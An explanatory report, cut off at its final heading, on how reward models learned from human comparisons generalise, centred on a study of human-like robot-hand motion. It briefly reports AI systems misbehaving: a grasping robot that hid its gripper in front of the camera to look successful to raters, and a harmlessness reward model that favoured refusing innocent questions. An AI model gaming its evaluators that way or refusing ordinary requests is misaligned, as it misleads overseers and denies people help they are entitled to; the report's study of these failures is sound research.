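# Reward models trained on human judgements: does learned human-likeness carry over to new objects and goals, and what else does it teach?

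## How human judgements become a reward, and what it means for the result to generalise

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. For example, a robot hand's policy turns joint angles and the position of an object into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into text. A trajectory records, in order, the situations and actions in one stretch of behaviour.

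For some goals, a programmer can write down the reward, such as points in a video game or the distance a walking robot covers. Nobody has a formula for a natural-looking hand movement, but most people can say which of two movements looks more natural. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability. People compare pairs of behaviours, a neural network called the reward model learns from their choices to score any behaviour, and the policy then trains on those scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a limit on how far the policy may drift from its starting point as part of the method. It also warns that RLHF can amplify the raters' biases and the reward model's errors as well as the desired behaviour.

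The method takes little human time. In the experiments that established it, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did during training. For the rest, the policy had only the reward model's estimate of what people would have chosen. So the reward model has to generalise to some extent even on a single task, without new objects or goals.

### From choices to scores

A preference pair is two behaviours, A and B, with a record of which one a person chose. To get from such records to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952; Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, call it the canonical formulation for language models. It assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

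P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9. The gap is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is 0.75. The reward model therefore predicts that people will choose A in 75% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%.

Training starts from arbitrary scores and changes the network to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person really made:

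loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the person chose A in the example, the loss is 0.29. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.39, and training pushes the gap three times as strongly in the opposite direction. When three out of four raters choose A, the pushes balance at a gap of 1.1.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 50 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. A reward model for human-likeness can therefore predict which of two movements probably looks more human-like, but not whether either one is human-like.

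### A backflip and a grasp that was not one

Researchers had been learning rewards from comparisons for some years when Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their system ran three processes at once. The policy acted in a simulator and trained on the current reward model's scores. The software picked pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and a person marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The reward model retrained on all the comparisons so far, scoring each clip as the sum of the rewards at its steps. The team also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make slips even when the better clip is obvious.

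OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. In that time, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. A reward function that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a much less elegant flip. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and the evidence is a video, so this is a striking demonstration more than a measurement.

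When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured part of the goal and the policy went wrong on the rest. In the video game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but did not learn to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The early comparisons covered clumsy play, and the policy later behaved in ways that nobody had judged.

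In the other failure, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the raters to be holding it. OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth. More comparisons from the same camera might not have helped. A reward model can predict human choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour if the raters cannot properly see the behaviour they are comparing.

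### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The Pong failure suggests an obvious precaution: don't let the policy wander far from the behaviour on which the reward model learned. For language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this with a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt x and a reply y, the policy trains on

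R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives the reply, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The constant β sets the price. At β = 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as probable as it was loses about 0.23 points.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Their raters judged only the style of a text, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, qualities that came from the starting model. The penalty slows over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the behaviour has stopped improving, but it cannot correct a score that is wrong for outputs close to the starting model's.

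The penalty is now used less widely. In *Lecture 10* of a course on language-model training, Lambert describes a small fixed β as common practice, but many recipes for reasoning models, where an automatic checker replaces the reward model, omit the penalty. Recent recipes for tool-using agents often omit it too.

### Why anyone rewards human-likeness

A task reward doesn't specify how the task should be done. If a robot hand is rewarded for getting the cap off a bottle, every motion that gets the cap off earns the reward. A hand with two dozen joints can do this in many ways, most of which look nothing like what a person would do. *SPARK* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, lists unnatural motion as a persistent problem of policies trained on task rewards alone. This report's running example is the robot hands in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*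 (2023), where Ding, Chen and colleagues describe fingers that twist around each other after a throw. They argue that people near such a robot might feel uncomfortable and unsafe and would trust it less, and that human-like movement also tends to save energy and spare the joints.

These are plausible motives, but the evidence for the part about people is thin. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 participants rated statements about human-like robot motion from 1 to 5. They agreed most that they preferred it (3.76) and least that they trusted it (3.24, not far above the midpoint). The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment on legible motion, which makes a robot's goal easy to guess early. People inferred the goal in 33% less time but did not feel safer. Legible motion is not the same as human-like motion, so this result is only indirect evidence.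 Still, it seems fair to assume that people mildly like human-likeness, and to ask for separate evidence for any claim that it makes robots safer.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

When someone reports that learned human-likeness generalises, they could mean any of three things.

Accuracy on new cases concerns the reward model alone, and means that it ranks unfamiliar behaviours as people would. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. A reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which was not used in the training, gave the same refusals low scores.

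To test reuse on new tasks, researchers take an existing reward model, use its scores to train a policy on a task that contributed no comparisons, and check whether the behaviour improves in the intended way. Ding and colleagues did this on four tasks with different objects or goals. Newer work such as *Robometer* (2026) also aims for this kind of reuse, with a single reward model for many tasks and many robot bodies.

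Spread to unrewarded situations concerns how the policy behaves where no reward model was scoring it. OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that turned out to favour mentions of goblins and gremlins, and applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. Spread can also be welcome. A designer would want a robot hand to keep its fingers untangled even in a task where nobody rewarded it for doing so.

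It is tempting to treat accuracy as the basic property and expect the rest to follow. There are good reasons not to.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training also depends on the distance between them. A reward model might separate graceful movements from terrible ones by a wide margin, yet give almost equal scores to the few movements that the current policy tends to make. Even if it ranks those few correctly, the policy has little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. It gives a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount, and the bound grows as the variance of the scores on the policy's own outputs shrinks. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times longer. The paper also proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that a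 perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy far more slowly than a very inaccurate one, and that a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another. Its experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

Malik and colleagues found a practical counterpart when they tested 113 reward models. Accuracy on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with success at picking the best of 16 ready-made answers. But in reinforcement learning, high scorers on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy when the reward model derived from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different mix of prompts. A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of examples, its audit distribution. Training exposes it to whatever the policy produces, the policy-induced distribution, which can be very different.

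The same difference can work in a reward model's favour. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. Their reward model was trained on the true reward, without any noise from human raters, but it still learned the wrong rule, which was to give a high reward if no goal block is visible and a low one otherwise. This rule worked on the training task because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When the researchers deleted the block, the reward model gave nearly the full reward even though the agent hadn't reached a goal. Yet in a new version of the world with a goal in both corners, a policy trained on this reward model did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The reward model's scores there were wrong, at about 0 on a goal block (where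 the true reward is 1) and slightly below 0 everywhere else, but reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, which was evidently enough to steer the policy. Success on one new task is still weak evidence about the next. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the world contained an object that erased the goals, the policy would learn to head straight for it.

A policy's good performance may not even be good evidence that its reward model works on the old task. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze reward models that had trained a simulated running robot, then used them to train new policies from scratch on the same task. When the original policy had trained longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better but the new policies did worse. This is probably because the comparisons had come to cover mostly good running,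 so the reward model had learned little about how to score a beginner's flailing. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal new policies in three simulated environments, using hand-written rewards corrected with human-style feedback. In one of those environments, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

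A correct reward does not guarantee a capable policy either. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a reward computed from the simulator's physical state stayed correct in new scenes, but in some of the example runs the policy trained on it failed to lower the gripper and put the object down.

Spread concerns the policy's behaviour in situations that the reward model does not score, whereas accuracy and reuse both concern situations that it does. Behaviour in unscored situations depends on how training changed a network that the policy uses in every situation, and on whether the developer later uses the policy's outputs as training data, as OpenAI did. Even a reward model with no errors could leave a policy with a habit that is right for catching a ball but wrong for handing someone a knife. Finding this problem requires observing the policy hand over a knife, because more thorough testing of the reward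 model would not reveal it.

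## One reward model for many robot-hand tasks: a worked case

Ding and colleagues trained their robot hands in Bi-DexHands, a set of simulated two-handed tasks that Chen, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The simulated hands are copies of the Shadow Hand, a commercial robot hand about the size and shape of a man's. Each has 24 joints, and a policy controls 20 of them. The tasks range from pushing a block, which babies can do at five or six months, to catching a thrown object, which children can do at about four years.

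A policy trained on only one of these tasks can often learn it, but Chen and colleagues found that skill hardly carried over from one task to another. A single policy trained on all 20 tasks earned an average reward of 8.9, compared with 32.5 for policies trained separately. On five new tasks, a method designed for quick adaptation earned 0.36, compared with 0.27 for random movement and 26.1 for separate training. Ding and colleagues therefore gave each task its own policies and shared only the reward model.

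### The case for one standard

They argue that natural movement follows a few physical principles whatever the task: use little energy, keep friction low and stay within the limits of the joints. If so, the reward model also learns something about throwing from comparisons of bottle-opening, and it can be used for tasks that nobody has labelled.

Research on human hands gives this some support. People move their fingers in coordinated patterns called synergies rather than controlling each muscle separately. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes one study that needed only five dimensions to represent the relevant grasping movements. Similarly, in *BiDex-100* (2026), a benchmark for two-handed robots, eight combinations of joint angles account for 80% of the variation in the posture of two hands with 44 joints between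 them, across 8,080 demonstrations. If hands mostly use a small set of postures, a shared standard for judging them is plausible. But the survey also reports that controlling a hand through a few such dimensions generalised poorly to new tasks and made it less dexterous. The remaining 20% of the variation in *BiDex-100* may distinguish tasks such as holding a pen and holding a pot.

One of Ding and colleagues' experiments counts against the physical part of the argument. On four tasks, they replaced the reward model with hand-written penalties for torque and energy use. Average success fell from 0.71 to 0.45 with the penalties, compared with 0.69 with the reward model. On the bottle-cap task it fell from 0.63 to zero, because the fingers that should have twisted the cap stayed almost straight. In other tasks the fingers still crossed or stuck out oddly. The team tried only one set of penalty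 weights, with five training runs per task, so more tuning might improve the results. Still, people evidently mean more by "human-like" than saving energy. The remaining argument is a guess that people judge hands by the same standard whatever the task. That could easily be false in some cases, since loose, open fingers look natural after a throw but alarming around a full cup.

### Four rounds of comparisons

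To start each round with a varied set of policies, the team trained ten per task from different random starts, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained this way tend to move alike, which would leave labellers few differences to judge, so the team also penalised a policy for actions that earlier policies were likely to take. In a test on three tasks, this penalty increased the average distance between trajectories by 11%, 7% and less than 1%, without noticeably reducing success. The gain is modest, and much of the variety probably came from the random starts and from recording each policy at several stages of its training.

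The first round produced about 12,300 recorded attempts and each later round about 4,100. Five labellers watched pairs of videos of the same task side by side and marked which looked more human-like, or "not sure". They made about 1,000 judgements a round at 10 to 20 seconds each, or about three to six hours of work, and no one had to wear a motion-capture glove or demonstrate the tasks.

The reward model then trained on all the comparisons so far, and the policies trained for another 5,000 episodes on a combined reward:

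reward = r_task + α · c · r_HF

Here r_task is the ordinary task reward, r_HF is the reward model's score, c is a running average of the size of the task reward, and α is a constant. Multiplying by c keeps the two parts in proportion, whether a task's rewards are 0.5 or 500. This formula keeps the task reward in the sum, unlike the language-model formula with its KL penalty. When the team tried the language-model formula, the hands scored well for human-likeness but performed the tasks poorly. The policies tuned with the combined reward then supplied the videos for the next round.

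Seventeen of the 20 tasks stayed in the study. The team dropped a kettle task, a door task and a cup-swinging task because the policies could rarely complete them. In the cup task, none of the policies had found a human-like way to swing the cup, so labellers had no good videos to prefer. The reward model's scores for that task also did not match the labellers' choices. Dropping a task because of this mismatch makes the remaining results look somewhat better than they should, since it removes a known failure of the reward model.

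### What the reward model can and cannot see

The reward model receives the 24 joint angles of one hand and the 20 commands sent to its motors for each of eight consecutive frames, a total of 352 numbers covering about a third of a second. It gets no information about the object, the forces on the fingertips, the hand's position in space or the other hand. The policy gets around 400 numbers at every step in most tasks, including where the object is and where it should go.

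This narrow input makes reuse easy. A new object or goal doesn't change the form of the input, so the same network can score any task that uses this hand, including tasks for one hand alone. The reward model also can't learn a rule such as "a ball near the palm is good", which would be useless for opening a door. It probably needs fewer comparisons too, because it has fewer inputs.

However, the labellers saw the whole scene, so they may have preferred a video because the hand caught the ball or because its grip on a handle looked secure. The reward model can only attribute that preference to finger angles and motor commands. Some information about contact may reach it indirectly, because each command is a target angle and a finger that stops short of its target has probably met something. But it can't directly distinguish a light grip from a crushing one, or a hand cupped around an egg from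 one cupped around air. *HumanTracker* (2026), which scores how well humanoid robots follow a reference movement, combines pose with contact, force and velocity to match human judgements of physical quality. Those judgements are of whole bodies, but contact surely matters at least as much for hands.

The labellers judged complete attempts lasting 20 to 600 steps, but the training software cut each attempt into overlapping eight-frame windows and gave every window the verdict on the whole. If the fingers tangled for half a second after an ordinary throw, the throw counted as less human-like too. Christiano and colleagues had instead added up the scores within a clip, so the network could learn which moments mattered. Cutting up the attempts turned 1,000 judgements into 100,000 to 200,000 training examples without adding any human opinions. It also gave long tasks more weight, since a 600-step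 attempt yields 593 windows and a 20-step attempt only 13.

The network's limited output range probably helps. Its last layer can only output values between −1 and 1, so the scores of two windows can differ by at most 2, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a predicted preference of at most 88%. The limit also means that a policy can gain no more than α · c per step from a bizarre posture that the reward model happens to score highly.

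Before tuning, the team compared the reward model's average scores for ten sets of policies with the labellers' preferences among them. The scores and preferences broadly agreed in the two tasks they show. In later rounds, the scores for different policies moved closer together, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign of finer judgement. It could also mean that there was little left for the policies to learn from the scores, which is the problem Razin and colleagues identified with nearly equal scores.

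### What the labellers preferred

The labellers evaluated the result by comparing videos of tuned and original policies, with 500 trials for each row below. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Comparison | Tuned preferred | Original preferred | Not sure | Tuned share of decided trials | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, after round one | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 53% | 0.9 |
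| Training tasks, after round four | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 73% | 7.1 |
| Four new tasks, after round four | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 66% | 4.3 |

The z column comes from a sign test, which measures how surprising the split would be if labellers were equally likely to choose either policy. It divides the difference between wins and losses by the square root of their sum. On the new tasks, the tuned policies won about 124 trials and lost 65, which gives 59/√189, or 4.3. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2. By this test, one round had no detectable effect, and four rounds had a clear effect that was smaller on the new tasks.

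The test assumes that the trials are independent, but they are not. The same five people judged all of them, and each task had only ten tuned policies. A policy with a conspicuous twitch will lose many trials for that one reason. A cruder test counts each training task once. After round one, the tuned policies were ahead in seven tasks and behind in eight. After round four, they were ahead in 15, level in one and behind in one. If labellers had no real preference, a split as lopsided as 15 to 1 would turn up about once in 2,000 studies. The improvement on the training tasks is therefore hard to explain by chance.

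The new tasks give weaker evidence. The tuned policies were ahead in all four, but chance alone would put the same side ahead in all four one time in eight. Much of the lead came from one task, in which two hands side by side pass a pen. The tuned policies won 79% of the decided trials in that task, compared with 59% to 63% in the others. Without it, z falls to about 2.6, assuming the team divided the trials evenly.

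Longer training may explain part of the difference. The original policies trained for 50,000 episodes on the new tasks, and the tuned policies then trained for 20,000 more with the reward model. The task reward already includes a small penalty for large actions, so extra training alone might make the hands move more calmly. A fairer comparison would give the original policies another 20,000 episodes without the reward model.

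Labellers unsurprisingly answered "not sure" in most trials, since the team had asked them to choose only when they saw a clear difference. On the new tasks, they judged a tuned policy clearly more human-like in one trial out of four and clearly less so in one out of eight. For the training tasks, Ding and colleagues' headline figure of a 22.3% improvement in preference is the gap between 35.7% and 13.4%.

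The same five labellers provided the judgements used to train the reward model and then judged the policies trained with it. Their ratings are good evidence that training made the hands move more in the way these five people liked, but little evidence that anyone else would agree, and the labellers sometimes disagreed among themselves. After several rounds, they may also have learned to recognise a tuned policy. Using five new judges would have taken the team a few hours.

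### What happened to success

On the training tasks, average success fell from 0.55 to 0.47, which Ding and colleagues describe as an expected trade-off between completing a task and looking human while doing it. On the new tasks, average success fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so the trade-off appears to have almost disappeared, but neither average is very informative.

The largest fall in success rate on the training tasks was in ShadowHand, the only one-handed task, from 0.98 to 0.40. That drop of 0.58 is about two fifths of the combined loss of 1.38 across the 17 tasks. However, the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.94 for the original 0.98. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so ten runs that average 0.98 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.15.

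It may be a misprint, or the 0.98 may be a count of successes instead of a rate. *Isaac Gym*, the paper on the simulator that Bi-DexHands runs on, reports consecutive successes per episode for its own Shadow Hand task of turning a cube in the hand, and good policies reach 20 or more. If the 0.98 is such a count, it means about one success per episode and should not be averaged with success rates. With ShadowHand left out of the average, success falls from 0.53 to 0.48, a loss of five points instead of eight.

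The remaining loss is spread over many tasks. Counting ShadowHand, success fell in 11 tasks, rose in four and stayed the same in two. Apart from ShadowHand, the largest falls were in grasping and placing an object (0.82 to 0.61) and opening a door inward (0.21 to 0.03). The largest rise was in pulling the cap off a pen (0.66 to 0.78), where labellers also favoured the tuned policies most strongly, by 74% to 0%. Most of these changes could be noise, because runs of the same task often differed by 0.2 to 0.4. But the overall decline is probably real, and a modest drop is expected when a second objective competes with the first.

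Ding and colleagues report that success rose after tuning in two of the four new tasks, from 0.51 to 0.52 and from 0.67 to 0.70. The standard deviations were about 0.36 over ten runs, so these rises are too small to distinguish from noise. In the task with an egg, success fell from 0.74 to 0.65. In the fourth task, where two hands side by side throw two objects at once, success was zero both before and after tuning. Since it could not fall any further, including this task makes the average look more stable than it is.

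The labellers still compared the failed throws in that task and preferred the tuned ones, which is reasonable, since a failed throw can look more or less human. But tuned policies can look more human and do much worse at the task. In the pot-lifting training task, labellers favoured the tuned policies by 32% to 8%, although success fell from 0.10 to zero.

### How new were the new tasks?

Chen and colleagues explain that Bi-DexHands users can choose an egg, a block or a pen as the object, and that the catching tasks accept almost any object of a suitable size because their reward depends only on the object's position and rotation. Judging by their names, two of the new tasks use a pen in catching tasks from the training set, and a third uses an egg in the grasp-and-place task. The fourth combines two elements that appeared separately in the training set, throwing two objects and having the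 hands side by side. The hands and the simulator were the same throughout.

The test is easier still because the reward model receives no information about the object. A pen gives it new input only to the extent that the fingers move differently around a pen than around a ball.

The task-by-task results fit this reading. The table pairs each new task with the training task it most resembles and gives the share of decided trials that the tuned policies won.

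| New task | Share won | Nearest training task | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side catch, pen | 79% | Side-by-side catch | 82% |
| Underarm catch, pen | 62% | Underarm catch | 62% |
| Two objects, side by side | 63% | Two objects, underarm | 54% |
| Grasp and place, egg | 59% | Grasp and place | 47% |

Each training task had only about 30 trials, half of them undecided, so the near-perfect match for the two pen tasks is partly luck. Still, the simplest explanation is that the reward model works about as well on a close variant as on the original. This is useful because a designer who changes the object can reuse the model instead of collecting new comparisons. It is still unknown how the model would do on a task unlike any of the 17, such as tying a knot or dealing cards.

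### The test on a real hand

The team also tuned two policies in simulation and ran them on a real Shadow Hand attached to a robot arm. One task was to pull the cap off a pen fixed to the table, and the other was to push a cube into a target area. The tuned policies did both tasks better than the original ones and moved more like a person, especially with the pen. Welte and Rayyes cite this as demonstrating that the policy is robust to the gap between simulation and reality.

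That is too generous, because the paper shows only two trials per policy for each task and gives no success rate. The pen task was also one of the 17 training tasks, and the one on which the labellers most clearly preferred the tuned policies in simulation, which made it the most favourable choice available. Smoother movements may plausibly transfer better to a real machine, since they depend less on motor behaviour and friction, which the simulator gets slightly wrong. But a few filmed attempts are weak evidence for this, and Ding and colleagues warn that tuning will not improve task completion in general.

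### What became of the method

Few groups seem to have taken this approach. Welte and Rayyes found only a handful of studies that used interactive human feedback to train dexterous robot hands, and in most of the others people corrected or guided the robot physically instead of comparing videos.

Newer work on robot hands still uses human priors that apply to many tasks, but mostly takes them from recordings of people. In *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025), a base policy first learns to follow recorded human finger movements. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) converts human hand motion into robot motion and uses that motion to steer exploration towards human-like strategies. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses Ding and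 colleagues' term, "task-agnostic", for a prior drawn from data on people handling objects.

In 2023, Ding and colleagues had good reasons to avoid recordings. Demonstrations needed special equipment and trained people, and somebody had to translate the motion of a human hand to a robot hand with different proportions. Later researchers evidently decided that the translation was worth the effort. They have also restored information about the object. The base policy in the affordance paper, for example, receives the object's state and a three-dimensional scan of its shape along with the finger positions. But using recordings changes what the training rewards. It rewards closeness to a recording, which is a measured form of human-likeness, and a movement can be far from every recording and still look natural to a person watching.

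Preference learning has also continued on robot arms with simpler grippers. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single judgement of a long task is ambiguous, because one attempt may be faster and the other more careful. Their raters name the qualities that matter, such as speed or smoothness, and compare the two attempts on each. Across six tasks, this improved performance by 38 percentage points over methods that used only success labels or a single overall preference. Ding and colleagues had already avoided some of this ambiguity by narrowing the question from "better" to "more human-like". But a labeller who sees one hand with a relaxed thumb and another with a smoother wrist still has to decide which matters more.

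Comparisons still have one practical advantage over recordings, which is that new tasks may need no new human data. *HandMimicX* (2026) trains a policy on more than 3,200 objects, each with hundreds of reference hand poses, and then fine-tunes it for every task with a video of a person handling the object. Ding and colleagues tuned policies for their four new tasks without collecting any new human data.

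## Collecting judgements: what raters mean by "more human-like"

Ding and colleagues had five people watch two complete attempts at a task and say which was more human-like, or answer "not sure". Each part of that procedure can vary, and other researchers have made different choices. A reward model learns whatever determined the raters' answers, even if that was not human-likeness.

### What to show, which answers to allow and whom to ask

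Some researchers show raters a real person as a reference. In *ViT-H* (2026), 20 volunteers watched a video of a human movement above two clips of a humanoid robot, and had to choose the clip that better transferred the movement to the robot. This gives all raters the same standard, but a robot that did the job in a different, equally natural way would lose. The researchers also need a recording for every task, which removes the main practical advantage of comparisons.

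*PAMoR* (2026), a paper on robots that express emotion through movement, used a rating scale instead. Raters saw each clip beside a neutral version of the same action and scored its naturalness from 1 to 5. The three methods scored near 3 or above. Comparing two of them directly would show which one raters found more natural, but not that both could still improve a lot.

Raters can judge more short clips per hour, and each judgement shows roughly which moment mattered. Whole attempts give raters more context. For example, fingers that fly open look like a mistake in a one-second clip, but like a throw if the rater also sees the ball leave the hand.

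Forcing a choice produces more usable labels, but some of them will be guesses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, and in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically. However, a "not sure" option gives the same label to two excellent movements, two terrible ones and two that the rater could not see properly. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, let raters answer "both" or "neither" when asked which movement was human-like. This takes no extra effort and recovers some of the information about absolute quality that the Bradley–Terry formula ignores.

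The raters in *ViT-H* were all volunteers with research backgrounds in computer vision or robotics, and 12 had worked on humanoids. They probably notice faults that others miss. The 12 raters in *PAMoR* had no connection with the project and did not know its hypotheses. If the aim is a robot that ordinary people find natural, they are the better judges, and they should not be able to guess which clip the researchers hope will win.

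Raters may not all mean the same thing by "human-like". The 21 participants in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* judged a robot's handwriting, then rated how much various factors had influenced them. Positioning came first (3.71 out of 5), followed by stroke order (3.57), force (3.52) and, well behind, speed (2.81). The standard deviations were about 1, so some participants relied on factors that others ignored. The ranking probably doesn't carry over to other tasks, since speed seems hard to ignore when judging a throw.

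### Looking human and matching recordings

Human-likeness can also be measured without raters. *HuBE* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, uses two common kinds of measure. Mean per-joint position error is the average distance between the robot's joints and the same joints in a recorded movement. Fréchet Motion Distance compares the statistics of a set of generated movements with those of a set of recorded human movements, so it doesn't need a matching recording for each attempt. It does assume that the recorded movements are appropriate.

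These measures are easy to compute and give the same answer every time, but they can disagree. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested how well various policies copied recorded movements. One method came closest on average, with a distance of 1.09 on a measure that tolerates differences in timing, but it stayed close for the whole movement in only 23% of cases. Another had a slightly worse distance of 1.14 but stayed close in 94% of cases. Any such measure has to weigh brief large errors against long small ones, and it may not weigh them as a viewer would. *Quality assessment of 3D human animation* (2025) concludes that automatic measures cannot replace studies with viewers. It also describes a compromise called MotionCritic, a network trained on people's preferences between generated movements to score motion automatically. Its scores estimate how human-like people would judge a movement to be and,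 like other learned estimates, may be inaccurate on new cases.

### More human-like, with less reward

Tirinzoni and colleagues also ran a rater study that separates human-likeness from task success. Their controller, FB-CPR, moves a simulated human body. During training, a second network learned to distinguish the controller's movements from about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings, while the controller learned to make the two harder to tell apart. The controller's human-likeness therefore came from recordings, not preference pairs. The team compared it with policies that a standard algorithm, TD3, had trained from scratch on each task's reward alone.

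Fifty raters watched pairs of videos, one of FB-CPR and one of TD3, in random positions and without knowing which was which. They judged separately whether each body had done the task and which one looked more human-like. On 45 tasks defined by a reward, such as moving forward or jumping, they found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On 50 tasks of reaching a given pose, the figures were 69% and 6%.

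FB-CPR earned only about 61% as much reward as TD3 on the first set of tasks, but raters thought the two succeeded about equally often. Much of TD3's extra reward evidently came from differences that a viewer wouldn't call doing the task better. On these tasks, reward alone therefore greatly exaggerates how much performance is lost by moving in a more human-like way. The pose tasks are less reassuring, because TD3 reached 98% of the poses by the automatic measure and FB-CPR reached 48%. The paper is unclear about how far raters noticed this difference.

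Raters sometimes called FB-CPR's movement human-like even in tasks they thought it had failed to complete. This suggests that people can judge human-likeness separately from task success when researchers ask about both, which is a good reason to ask about both. The 83% is less impressive than it looks because TD3 had no incentive to move naturally. For each task, the team also picked the best-scoring of three TD3 runs, which may have favoured runs that exploited the reward in odd ways.

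### Do people want human-likeness?

Preference is a separate matter again, and the largest body of evidence comes from chatbots. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds by asking how much more naturally it follows "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

score(text) = log [ P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text) ]

The probabilities come from GPT-2, an old language model. "Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code gets a negative one. Four annotators largely agreed with one another, and their judgements matched the scores reasonably well.

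The team applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of human preferences. In all five, the answers people preferred sounded less human than the ones they rejected. The largest difference was 4%, in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. For greetings, the preferred answers sounded 3% more human, but that difference was not statistically significant.

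A difference of 4% is small, and its cause is uncertain. Several of these datasets compare many different models, and if the weaker ones are chattier, people may reject their answers for being weak. A better test is to change the tone of a single model. Cheng and colleagues did this by training a model on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-sounding one. On 500 prompts where the tone clearly differed, raters preferred the new model's answer in 40% of cases and the original's in 36%, a gap that could easily be chance. Some raters found the original friendly and personable. Others found the new answers more concise, or objected to an AI saying it was sorry when, as they saw it, it cannot feel anything. These results suggest that people have no strong general preference for chatbots that sound human, and that some people dislike them.

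Robots may be different. *ELEGNT* (2025) compared expressive movement with purely functional movement in a non-humanoid robot. Raters found the expressive robot more human-like and were more willing to interact with it, and expressive movement had its clearest advantage in social tasks. These two studies rule out using "which do you prefer?" as a substitute for "which is more human-like?", because the answers would roughly agree for the robot but slightly conflict in the other study.

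What people approve of also differs from what they do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of language models, each made up of a base model and a version with further training, typically on example answers and human preferences. They gave both models the history of a game up to the point where a real person had to make a decision, such as whether to accept an offer, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. Over 10,050 decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games, the base model's probabilities tracked people's choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models received identical plain-text prompts, the base model still did better about five times as often as the further-trained one.

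Their explanation is that raters reward fair and cooperative answers, while people in long games bluff and retaliate. The cases where the further-trained models did better fit this explanation. They were games played only once (4.1 to 1), choices between lotteries (2.2 to 1), and the first round of the long games, before anyone had anything to retaliate for. The comparison can't separate the effect of preferences from that of the other training, and predicting a person's choice is not the same as acting like a person. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the phrase "human-like". A rater who compares two robot hands may well choose the one that moves as a hand ought to, even though real people fumble, regrip and change their minds.

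### What else a label records

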